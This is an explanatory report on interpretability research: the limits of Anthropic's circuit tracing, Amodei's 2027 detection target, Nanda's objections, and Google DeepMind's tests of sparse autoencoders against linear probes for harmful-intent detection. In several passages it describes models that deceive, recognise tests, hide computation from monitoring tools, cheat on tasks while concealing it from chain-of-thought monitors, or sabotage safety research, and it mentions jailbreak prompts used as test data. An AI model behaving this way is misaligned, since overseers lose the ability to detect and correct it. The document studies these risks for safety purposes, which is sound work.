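### Where circuit tracing failed

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases they published, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

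Many failures came from leaving out attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature for the correct option was active at B, but not how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns.

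Unusual inputs also caused problems. In one prompt, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling the capitalization and spelling. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. This failure is worrying for a safety method because people who try to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

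The features were often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. Their labels were unreliable too. In the work on addition, the team could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, and it discovered that several labels based only on ordinary examples were wrong. It has no comparable check for something like a refusal.

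### How close the team came to a complete account

All three projects found real features. Changing the features had the effects the researchers expected, in models ranging from a one-layer model to a commercial product. Some results, such as a model planning a rhyme, would be hard to explain if the features were only patterns that people had read into the data.

Explaining most of a model is much harder. Only the one-layer experiment came close, and it covered a single block of neurons in a model too weak to be useful. The Sonnet experiment suggested that the first step of the plan was possible in principle but far too expensive with existing methods. Its 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 79%, because the 65% measures variation in activations and the 79% measures the effect on predictions.

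Circuit tracing went furthest in explaining how features work together, but the explanations were incomplete even for single prompts. In graphs for the 18-layer model, before simplification, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. The corrected replacement model could also reach the right answer by a different route from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. One cause may be that a cross-layer feature can skip steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder without cross-layer connections showed a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into its first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but could hide steps that the model takes.

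The team also changed what it was explaining. Olah had wanted to show that a model would not deliberately do something in any situation, whereas an attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections that hold across all prompts. They succeeded for small areas such as addition, but most of the wider map was hard to understand because superposition creates many strong connections between unrelated features. To filter these out, they gave more weight to connections between features often active together in ordinary text. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but it could discard connections that matter only in rare situations, which were the ones Olah most wanted to rule out.

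## Anthropic's target of detecting most model problems by 2027

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This aim is looser than Olah's because it allows for some missed problems, whereas a single missing feature could prevent Olah's from being met.

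### A brain scan for models

Amodei argued that many of AI's risks arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. Developers can test for deception by talking to a model, but he compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He thought this lack of visibility also explained why people disagreed so much about the danger. In April 2025 there was no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world conditions, and nobody could inspect a model to see whether it was planning to. Not being able to see a model's reasoning also meant that developers could find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. Lenders couldn't use these models to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation.

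In the long term, he hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and gaps in the model's abilities. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning a model, training it further to fix the problems they found, and then scanning it again.

The comparison is imperfect because training can produce a model that passes a test without fixing the fault, whereas patients don't learn to fool an MRI machine. In a footnote, Amodei therefore recommended keeping the scan separate from training. He wanted developers to be very reluctant to train a model directly to get a good scan, and to avoid using scan results to guide training too many times.

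Suppose a scan misses a deceptive model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps retraining and rescanning until the model passes. If the retraining never removes the deception and the scans' errors are independent, the model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing within ten rounds. Training against the scan directly would be worse, because it would reward the model for whatever the scan can't detect.

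### The race and what Amodei asked for

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how they worked. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), which could be years after such systems arrived. The 2027 target was for a less complete diagnostic method, and he argued that partial progress would still help.

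His optimism came mainly from the new work on circuits and from an experiment in which teams looked for a fault that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. He acknowledged that much work remained, since he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the roughly 12 million working features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cover only about 1% of them.

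Amodei wanted Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, so competitors who disliked this should invest more too. He also encouraged academics to join, especially neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network far more easily than from a brain.

He did not want governments to mandate scans yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

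### What would count as success

The essay doesn't define the target any further, and almost every word of it matters.

The meaning of "most" depends on what one counts. If a model has 95 minor faults and five dangerous ones, a scan could find 95% of its problems and miss all five dangerous ones. Nobody has a full list of a real model's problems, so nobody can calculate the percentage. "Reliably" should cover false alarms as well as misses, since a scan that flags every model would detect every problem. It is also unclear whether interpretability has to find the problems by itself or can be combined with behavioural tests, and whether the target applies to the newest models or to older ones that researchers have had time to study. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

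A fair test of this target would give auditors a large set of models, some with hidden faults and some without, and not tell them which were which. Only some auditors would have access to the models' internals, and the difference between the two groups' scores would measure what interpretability added. The experiment Amodei cited was a small step toward such a test. The main weakness of this design is that faults researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

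Detecting most problems would be useful, but it would not make a clean scan very reassuring. Suppose that 10 models in 100 have a serious hidden problem, and that a scan catches six of them and raises no false alarms. Four of the 94 models that pass still have the problem, so the chance that a model has it falls from 10% before the scan to about 4% after passing. To lower that to about 0.1%, the scan would have to catch 99% of the models with the problem.

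### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who had worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading Google DeepMind's team, published a reply in a personal capacity in May 2025. He wrote it to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then added a correction saying that, on a closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. Amodei's essay has a footnote denying that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda said he had once believed the stronger claim himself. He stood by his arguments because he also rejected the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful systems.

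The case for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. Nanda thought people who made this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests, even though interpretability has deep problems of its own even when models aren't deceptive.

The tools leave errors, and researchers can misread the features they find. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is really doing, so they have to judge their progress by indirect measures of varying quality. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he couldn't be sure. Most of the best results also came from toy models or older language models. He thought researchers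 could probably scale the methods up, but only with a lot of help from AI, which would be another source of error.

For anyone deciding whether to release a model, his most important objection is that it is hard to prove something is absent. As with Olah's list of features, a failed search for deception might only mean that the researchers missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out. He was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to certify that it is safe.

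Finally, a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Nanda thought this was probably harder than faking outputs, but possible.

He was somewhat uncertain about these views. They might no longer hold if developers changed how they train models, or if a very large number of AI researchers could, for instance, inspect every feature in a dictionary one by one.

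### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda preferred to combine methods that fail in different ways. If each of two safeguards misses 20% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing. Nanda suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Five safeguards that each miss 20% would achieve that if their misses were independent, which is unlikely in practice. Interpretability can still help, even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it sometimes catches what they miss.

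He thought a probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does and trigger a slower, more compute-intensive monitor when it detects something suspicious. Steering vectors might make a model believe that it isn't being tested, which would make behavioural tests more informative. When a model does something strange, interpretability could suggest explanations for researchers to check by other means. He also saw room to improve behavioural methods. Developers could question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or edit a model's chain of thought so that it already contains the conclusion that the model isn't being tested.

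Nanda and Amodei disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Nanda's standard was near-certainty about systems far more intelligent than people, while the 2027 target is to detect most problems in the models of that time. Anthropic could therefore meet the target even if Nanda is right. His reply much more directly challenges Amodei's longer-term bet on a reliable scan for very advanced AI.

### Nanda's interview of September 2025

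In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had once thought researchers might understand everything important in a model. He now saw no "realistic world" in which they would understand enough to give robust guarantees, and he didn't expect any other method to provide them. He compared such guarantees to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously to seeing a high chance that it would matter a medium amount.

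In the highlights that the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, published, Nanda described how researchers can misread a successful experiment. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a user asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But if a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". The edit had probably made Rome so prominent that it masked the old fact without erasing it. Anyone who used a similar edit to remove knowledge of biological weapons could wrongly think they had succeeded.

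Nanda agreed with Amodei about keeping scans out of training. He thought a model would struggle to evade a good scan largely because it gets little feedback on whether it has succeeded, and training against the scan would supply that feedback. He cited an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model's chain of thought to look good. The model still cheated on tasks but stopped mentioning it.

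He was also less worried than one might expect about interpretability falling behind as AI sped up AI research. AI can also speed up interpretability research, which needs relatively little of the computing power he expected to become the bottleneck. The danger was that a misaligned AI might sabotage the work.

Amodei had also urged more people to enter interpretability research. Nanda wanted more people in every area of AI safety, but he thought interpretability attracted too large a share of them and advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

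### The target by December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic set a more specific goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is preserved in *Previous goals*, the company's archive of old roadmap entries. By October 1, 2026, its alignment assessments, which examine how Claude tends to behave, would use interpretability alongside other techniques. Anthropic would aim for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test its arguments thoroughly, probably by running the assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It had high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. One concern was that there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release.

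This goal was easier to check than the 2027 target but much less demanding. Interpretability could provide extra signal by revealing a few things that behavioural tests had missed, without coming close to detecting most problems.

On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, which are its published reports on its models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The company marked other goals as completed that day, but said it was retiring this one while it thought about which goals are most effective for alignment. Its update described how widely it used interpretability, but not how much interpretability had added to behavioural tests. None of the roadmap's five remaining dated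 goals is about interpretability.

Anthropic's own case for the safety of its models looks more like Nanda's combination of safeguards than a scan that everyone trusts. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. It drew on four lines of evidence: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and a review of how it had trained the models in question. Based on each one alone, it rated such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

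None of this amounts to reliable detection of most problems. As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than a month away if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and a little over a year away if it means the end. The interpretability team has just announced its shift toward nearer-term safety work in Lindsey's update.

Meanwhile, AI capabilities have advanced about as fast as Amodei feared. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In 2025 Amodei had doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down, comparing the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. By September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers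 used it to advance alignment. Interpretability was one of four areas he wanted to spend the time on, according to Ball's summary in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Ball objected that work in all four produces knowledge that stays inside the company. But Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them. With that access, they might be able to check any claim that the company has met its 2027 target.

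## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its March 2025 decision

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was no longer prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. Few groups had invested as much in the method, but when the team tried using it to detect harmful requests, an ordinary linear probe did better.

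### What the team had built by 2024

In its first progress update, in April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Its researchers then published two new designs, Gated autoencoders in May and JumpReLU autoencoders in July.

JumpReLU addresses the shrinking that the sparsity penalty causes. In the invented example of the locked-out resident, the autoencoder turned values of 2 and 3 into 1.8 and 2.8. A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets any value below it to zero and leaves the rest alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the 2 and the 3 would come through intact, and the interference of 0.2 would still disappear. The penalty is different too, because it depends on how many features are active and not on how large their values are:

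L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero values in f, so the autoencoder gains nothing by making an active feature smaller.

The team then used this design for Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's family of small models with public weights. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the main release had more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. The release covered every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. Training took more than 20% as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

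Lieberum and colleagues hoped that autoencoders might eventually help fix hallucinations and prevent deception by AI agents, but they wrote that the field had no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. They mostly reported how many features were active at once and how much worse the model's predictions became when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's copy, neither of which measures whether the features are useful.

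### A test on harmful requests

In a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their tests of sparse autoencoders. They thought the autoencoders were clearly finding some real structure. But when you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, the features that become active often don't fit any clear explanation. The researchers were no longer sure that a model has a single true set of concepts to find.

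An imperfect method could still be good enough for many purposes, such as detecting when a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with such problems, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. The team looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, had an objective measure of success, and seemed likely to suit autoencoders.

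Google DeepMind's researchers chose to test probes on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features, so it has fewer ways to learn such differences. If those features matched the concepts that define harmful intent, the sparse probe should be more accurate on the unfamiliar prompts.

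The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and put alarming text inside harmless requests, for example by asking how many words the text contained. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

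The final test used other datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but aren't. It also used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the probes' training data. For example, one training jailbreak asks the model to act in a television show, while one in the test asks it to play an "evil confidant". There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. All the probes used activations from one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

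### Why the linear probe won

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

The best single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, sparse probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, although the team had predicted the opposite. The gap was fairly small for probes with five or more features, and in some cases the best single feature from a retrained autoencoder also came close to the linear probe. But the linear probe takes almost no effort to train, while the autoencoders had been a very large engineering project.

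Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. These probes were not limited to a few features, so any drop in score must come from the copying. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, the latter meaning that the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly. The autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe needed to recognise harmful intent in a new setting, which a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed.

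The team suspected that it had trained its autoencoders on the wrong text. Even for the chat model, it had used ordinary documents formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. The researchers retrained some autoencoders from scratch on real chats and fine-tuned others by continuing their training on chats. Both methods helped about equally, but they closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Several variations made no clear difference, including one that added the probes' training prompts to the autoencoders' training data. The researchers thought this was odd and wondered whether their measurements were too noisy to show small improvements.

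The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this without the autoencoders. They fixed it and some other formatting differences before running the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

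The reason the sparse probes lost is less clear. The autoencoder may be missing some of the relevant concepts, or may have learned distorted versions of them. It may also have features for accidental patterns as well as real ones, in which case a sparse probe won't necessarily select the real ones. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true, and said they were much less sure than before that an ideal autoencoder should give the better probes.

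A commenter on the update suggested that the model might have a concept that is 98% correlated with harmful intent as the datasets define it, but not identical to it. A perfect autoencoder would find the model's concept and so perform worse than a probe trained on the researchers' labels. But you need the model's own concept to predict what it will do. The commenter proposed testing whether features could predict a refusal from part of a prompt. That would have been a better test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works, though a company that wants to block harmful requests will still care more about its own definition of harmful intent.

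The linear probe also performed so well that the autoencoders could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues had been willing to count a near-tie as a success if the sparse probe worked in a usefully different way, so the result was still evidence against the autoencoders, but a task that is difficult for linear probes would have been more informative.

### Absorption, false negatives and other defects

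Smith and colleagues had other reasons for pessimism. When a feature is only weakly active, its activity often doesn't fit its label. Features also have poor sensitivity, meaning that they are often inactive on inputs where they should be active. These false negatives are easy to miss because people usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Both should be active on a text about algebra, since algebra is part of mathematics. But the autoencoder can build the mathematics direction into the algebra feature and reconstruct the activations just as well with only that feature active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The mathematics feature then no longer responds to algebra, though it still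 looks fine to anyone reading its examples, which are all about mathematics. A deception feature with the same fault would miss some kinds of deception, and its label would not show which ones.

Other features are active far too often, including some that respond to more than 10% of tokens and seem to have no clear meaning. The JumpReLU penalty doesn't discourage them, because it depends only on the average number of active features. Two features that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one that is active on 19% and one on 1%. The team tried adding a term based on the square of each feature's frequency. In this example, the squares add up to 0.020 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven one, so the added term penalizes very common features more heavily.

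The change removed most of the common features but reduced accuracy modestly. The researchers weren't confident that they had improved anything. The common features might represent something real that nobody has understood yet, or the new penalty might break each one into several rarer features that are equally hard to interpret.

They also found that the usual interpretability score can hide the problem, because it averages over all the features in a dictionary, however often each is active. An autoencoder could score well by having thousands of easily understood features for particular pairs of words, even if a few incomprehensible ones accounted for nearly all the activity. The researchers recommended giving more weight to the features that are active most often.

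### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of one experiment. They also relied on outside work, including failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models and steer them with sparse autoencoders, and on a broader study of probes. That study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement followed from another. It isn't fully independent of the Google DeepMind work, since Nanda supervised it and Rajamanoharan advised on it.

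For each dataset, the researchers found the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, from simple linear probes to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks a method by its score on a separate validation set and only then sees its score on the final test. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with autoencoder probes added to the choice. The difference between the two final scores is what the practitioner gains from having autoencoders. Picking the method by its final test score would have favored the larger set, because adding methods cannot lower the best test score and may raise it by luck.

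With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help mainly when it is hard to train an ordinary probe, so they also tested four such conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
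| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | Often worse than a linear probe |

The validation set is misleading when its labels are wrong or when the final test uses a different kind of input. In those two conditions, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with a linear probe.

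The failures on unfamiliar inputs illustrate false negatives. One task was to say whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and a single feature scored 0.99 on it in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's score fell to 0.64. It wasn't active at all on the French phrase, which suggests it was closer to a feature for the English words than for living rooms.

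The researchers also tested eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, including Google DeepMind's two. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This casts doubt on the value of much of the earlier work on new designs, which had mostly aimed for more accurate copies at a given level of sparsity. More accurate copies had apparently not led to much better probes.

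### Early successes that disappeared

An earlier experiment by Anthropic researchers had found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting prompts about the misuse of biology. The Anthropic researchers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

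But the researchers thought the comparison was now unfair to the standard methods. A feature's highest value is meaningful because the feature usually represents one thing, while the highest value of a single raw activation usually isn't meaningful. They therefore built a linear probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win, and had several times been excited by results that vanished once they found a stronger alternative. For example, one autoencoder feature seemed to identify mislabelled sentences in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with about 25% of the labels, so many of the labels were probably wrong. But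 a linear probe could also identify mislabelled sentences.

Even so, the autoencoder made such problems much easier to find, partly because websites like Neuronpedia already had labels for its features. Kantamneni and Engels thought people using autoencoders might win a contest to investigate something quickly. They also pointed out that a linear probe finds one direction at a time, so it could miss an accidental pattern that was the second or third most important.

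One commenter argued that an ideal autoencoder might fail these tests too. The researchers used the same layer for every dataset, and the model might not represent the relevant concept clearly at that layer, or at any layer. A standard probe can make up for this by combining loosely related information, but a probe with 16 autoencoder features can't do so as easily. A respondent conceded that using several layers would be fairer, though it probably wouldn't change much, and agreed that the results matter little to anyone who only wants to use autoencoders to discover things they weren't looking for.

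### Anthropic's auditing game

Autoencoders have done best at discovery. The experiment that encouraged Amodei was an auditing game, which Anthropic researchers ran shortly before Google DeepMind's announcement. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the systems that score models during training would reward, including things it had never been rewarded for. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

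The successful teams used autoencoders, along with tests of the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. Nobody told the teams which concept to look for, so this is better evidence that autoencoders can help discover concepts than the probing experiments could have provided. But comparing the teams doesn't show how much autoencoders contributed, because the unsuccessful team also lacked the training data.

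The training data was very important. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped run the game, later cited it as a case where autoencoders had first seemed to be the best tool, but semantic search, a simple alternative, then did well. Semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning to a query, even if they use different words. Anyone with the training data can use it without looking inside the model.

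Later audits have also given mixed results. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify hidden behaviours in a range of models, using one extra tool at a time. Autoencoders gave it little help with any kind of model. Black-box tools were the most successful. White-box tools as a group helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one set of models, but the best black-box tools did better even there.

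*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on medical models with deliberately planted biases. All three white-box tools, including autoencoders, helped an auditing agent find biases about race, but steering, one of the other tools, made the agent less successful at finding biases about age. Averaging the results could therefore be misleading, since a tool's value depends on the problem it is used to find.

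### Whether clearer features are more useful

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used 90 autoencoders on three small models to test the common assumption that a feature with a clear meaning is also good for controlling a model. One language model judged how well short descriptions of the features predicted when they would be active. Another judged how well the features steered the small models toward a chosen concept without making their answers worse.

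The link between interpretability and steering was positive but weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. If you picked two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected features that had a large effect on the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering by about 53% over the best existing selection method, but the link with interpretability disappeared. Their measure of interpretability was automatic, so it might have missed something that a careful person would see. The result still suggests that making features easier to describe doesn't necessarily make them more useful.

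Some of the poor results may be due to bad feature labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited a benchmark on which autoencoders had steered much worse than simple alternatives. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model to label the features. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. The autoencoders then performed almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though still worse than asking the model to include the concept. However, this method needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders was that they could find concepts without it.

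Nobody knows a real model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than this data, but a method that misses so many known features is a poor basis for claims about every feature in a model.

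### Marks's two readings of a strong baseline

In the discussion that followed Google DeepMind's update, Marks described two conclusions that researchers can draw when a simple method matches an autoencoder. One is that the task was easier than people thought, so the autoencoder's success on it was never very impressive. The other is that fewer tasks need interpretability than people thought, so the whole field matters less.

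Marks thought the right conclusion depended on which simple method succeeded. Semantic search doesn't use a model's internals, so its success in the auditing game counted almost entirely against interpretability in general. Using linear probes to find faults in a dataset is arguably a kind of interpretability, so their success counted mostly against autoencoders and in favor of another interpretability method. Marks didn't consider it interpretability to use a probe only as a classifier, without studying the direction it finds.

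By that standard, Google DeepMind's main result is a problem for more than sparse autoencoders. Its linear probe, a plain classifier, solved the task without explaining anything. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the update, said in the same discussion that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. The probe still needed access to the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without white-box methods.

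Marks also argued that the experiment had really tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. On this view, even if an autoencoder broke a model's activations into perfectly clear concepts with nothing missing, a probe using a few of them might not cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Nanda replied that people care about the concept of harmful intent, and that a large gap meant the autoencoder had failed to find it, whatever the reason. He also said that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and that it was only one of several reasons for the decision.

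Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals. If the autoencoder had captured everything, the reconstruction would have been exact and the probe would have done equally well. This result is direct evidence that the features were incomplete, so it is the most relevant part of the experiment for anyone who hoped to list them all.

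Marks acknowledged that many people had valued autoencoders as a step toward a complete and accurate account of a model, and that these people "probably do have a big update to make". Marks had never expected such an account, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

Marks thought its best use was to oversee a model's thinking when no available data isolates the part you care about. Suppose a model learns to guess people's jobs from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. If gender and job always go together in the training data, more training on the same data won't separate them. Marks and others had used autoencoder features to find the parts of a model that responded to gender and remove their influence, without examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also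 worked well, so this task, too, was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

Marks thought it would be harder to collect data that separates a model telling people what it believes from one telling them what *they* believe. The two would give the same answers whenever the people checking them were right. This seems a much stronger case for looking inside the model, but researchers would still need to show that simple alternatives can't do as well. Two follow-up posts made this a general recommendation. According to *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, researchers can support a claimed insight by using it to solve a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends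 leaving problems that are easy to detect from behaviour to standard machine learning.

Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objected to judging autoencoders by tasks with known answers. He argued that methods which learn without labels are powerful because they can reveal something new. Nanda agreed that autoencoders were still promising for finding unexpected things. But early hopes had been much more ambitious, that autoencoders would give a crisp and ideally complete description of a model's concepts, and he thought such a description should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

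### What "deprioritise" meant

The team stopped prioritizing basic autoencoder research "for the moment". It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, and to study models deliberately made deceptive and models that reason at length before they answer. It speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, because much of that investment made sense only if autoencoders were going to transform interpretability. The team now thought this was unlikely to happen soon and might never happen. Its judgement also covered transcoders, a related tool that Anthropic used to build its attribution graphs.

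Smith and colleagues still wanted to use sparse autoencoders to explore data and investigate strange behaviour, and they didn't think everyone should stop working on them. They encouraged others to work on specific defects and to worry less about small improvements in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They said they might return to the work if someone made real progress on the main problems, since it is very hard to tell in advance which flaws are permanent.

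One promising sign was that a design called the Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption. It trains a small dictionary inside a larger one and requires the small one to work by itself. If the small dictionary has a feature for mathematics but none for algebra, the mathematics feature has to respond to algebra too.

The team used this design in a second, much larger collection, released in December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built it because so many researchers were using autoencoders to study how models work, and because Anthropic's circuit tracing had shown the value of following features across layers. The collection includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also includes the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used, but only for the two smallest models,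 because these transcoders take much more compute to train.

According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The company presented the project as a way to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

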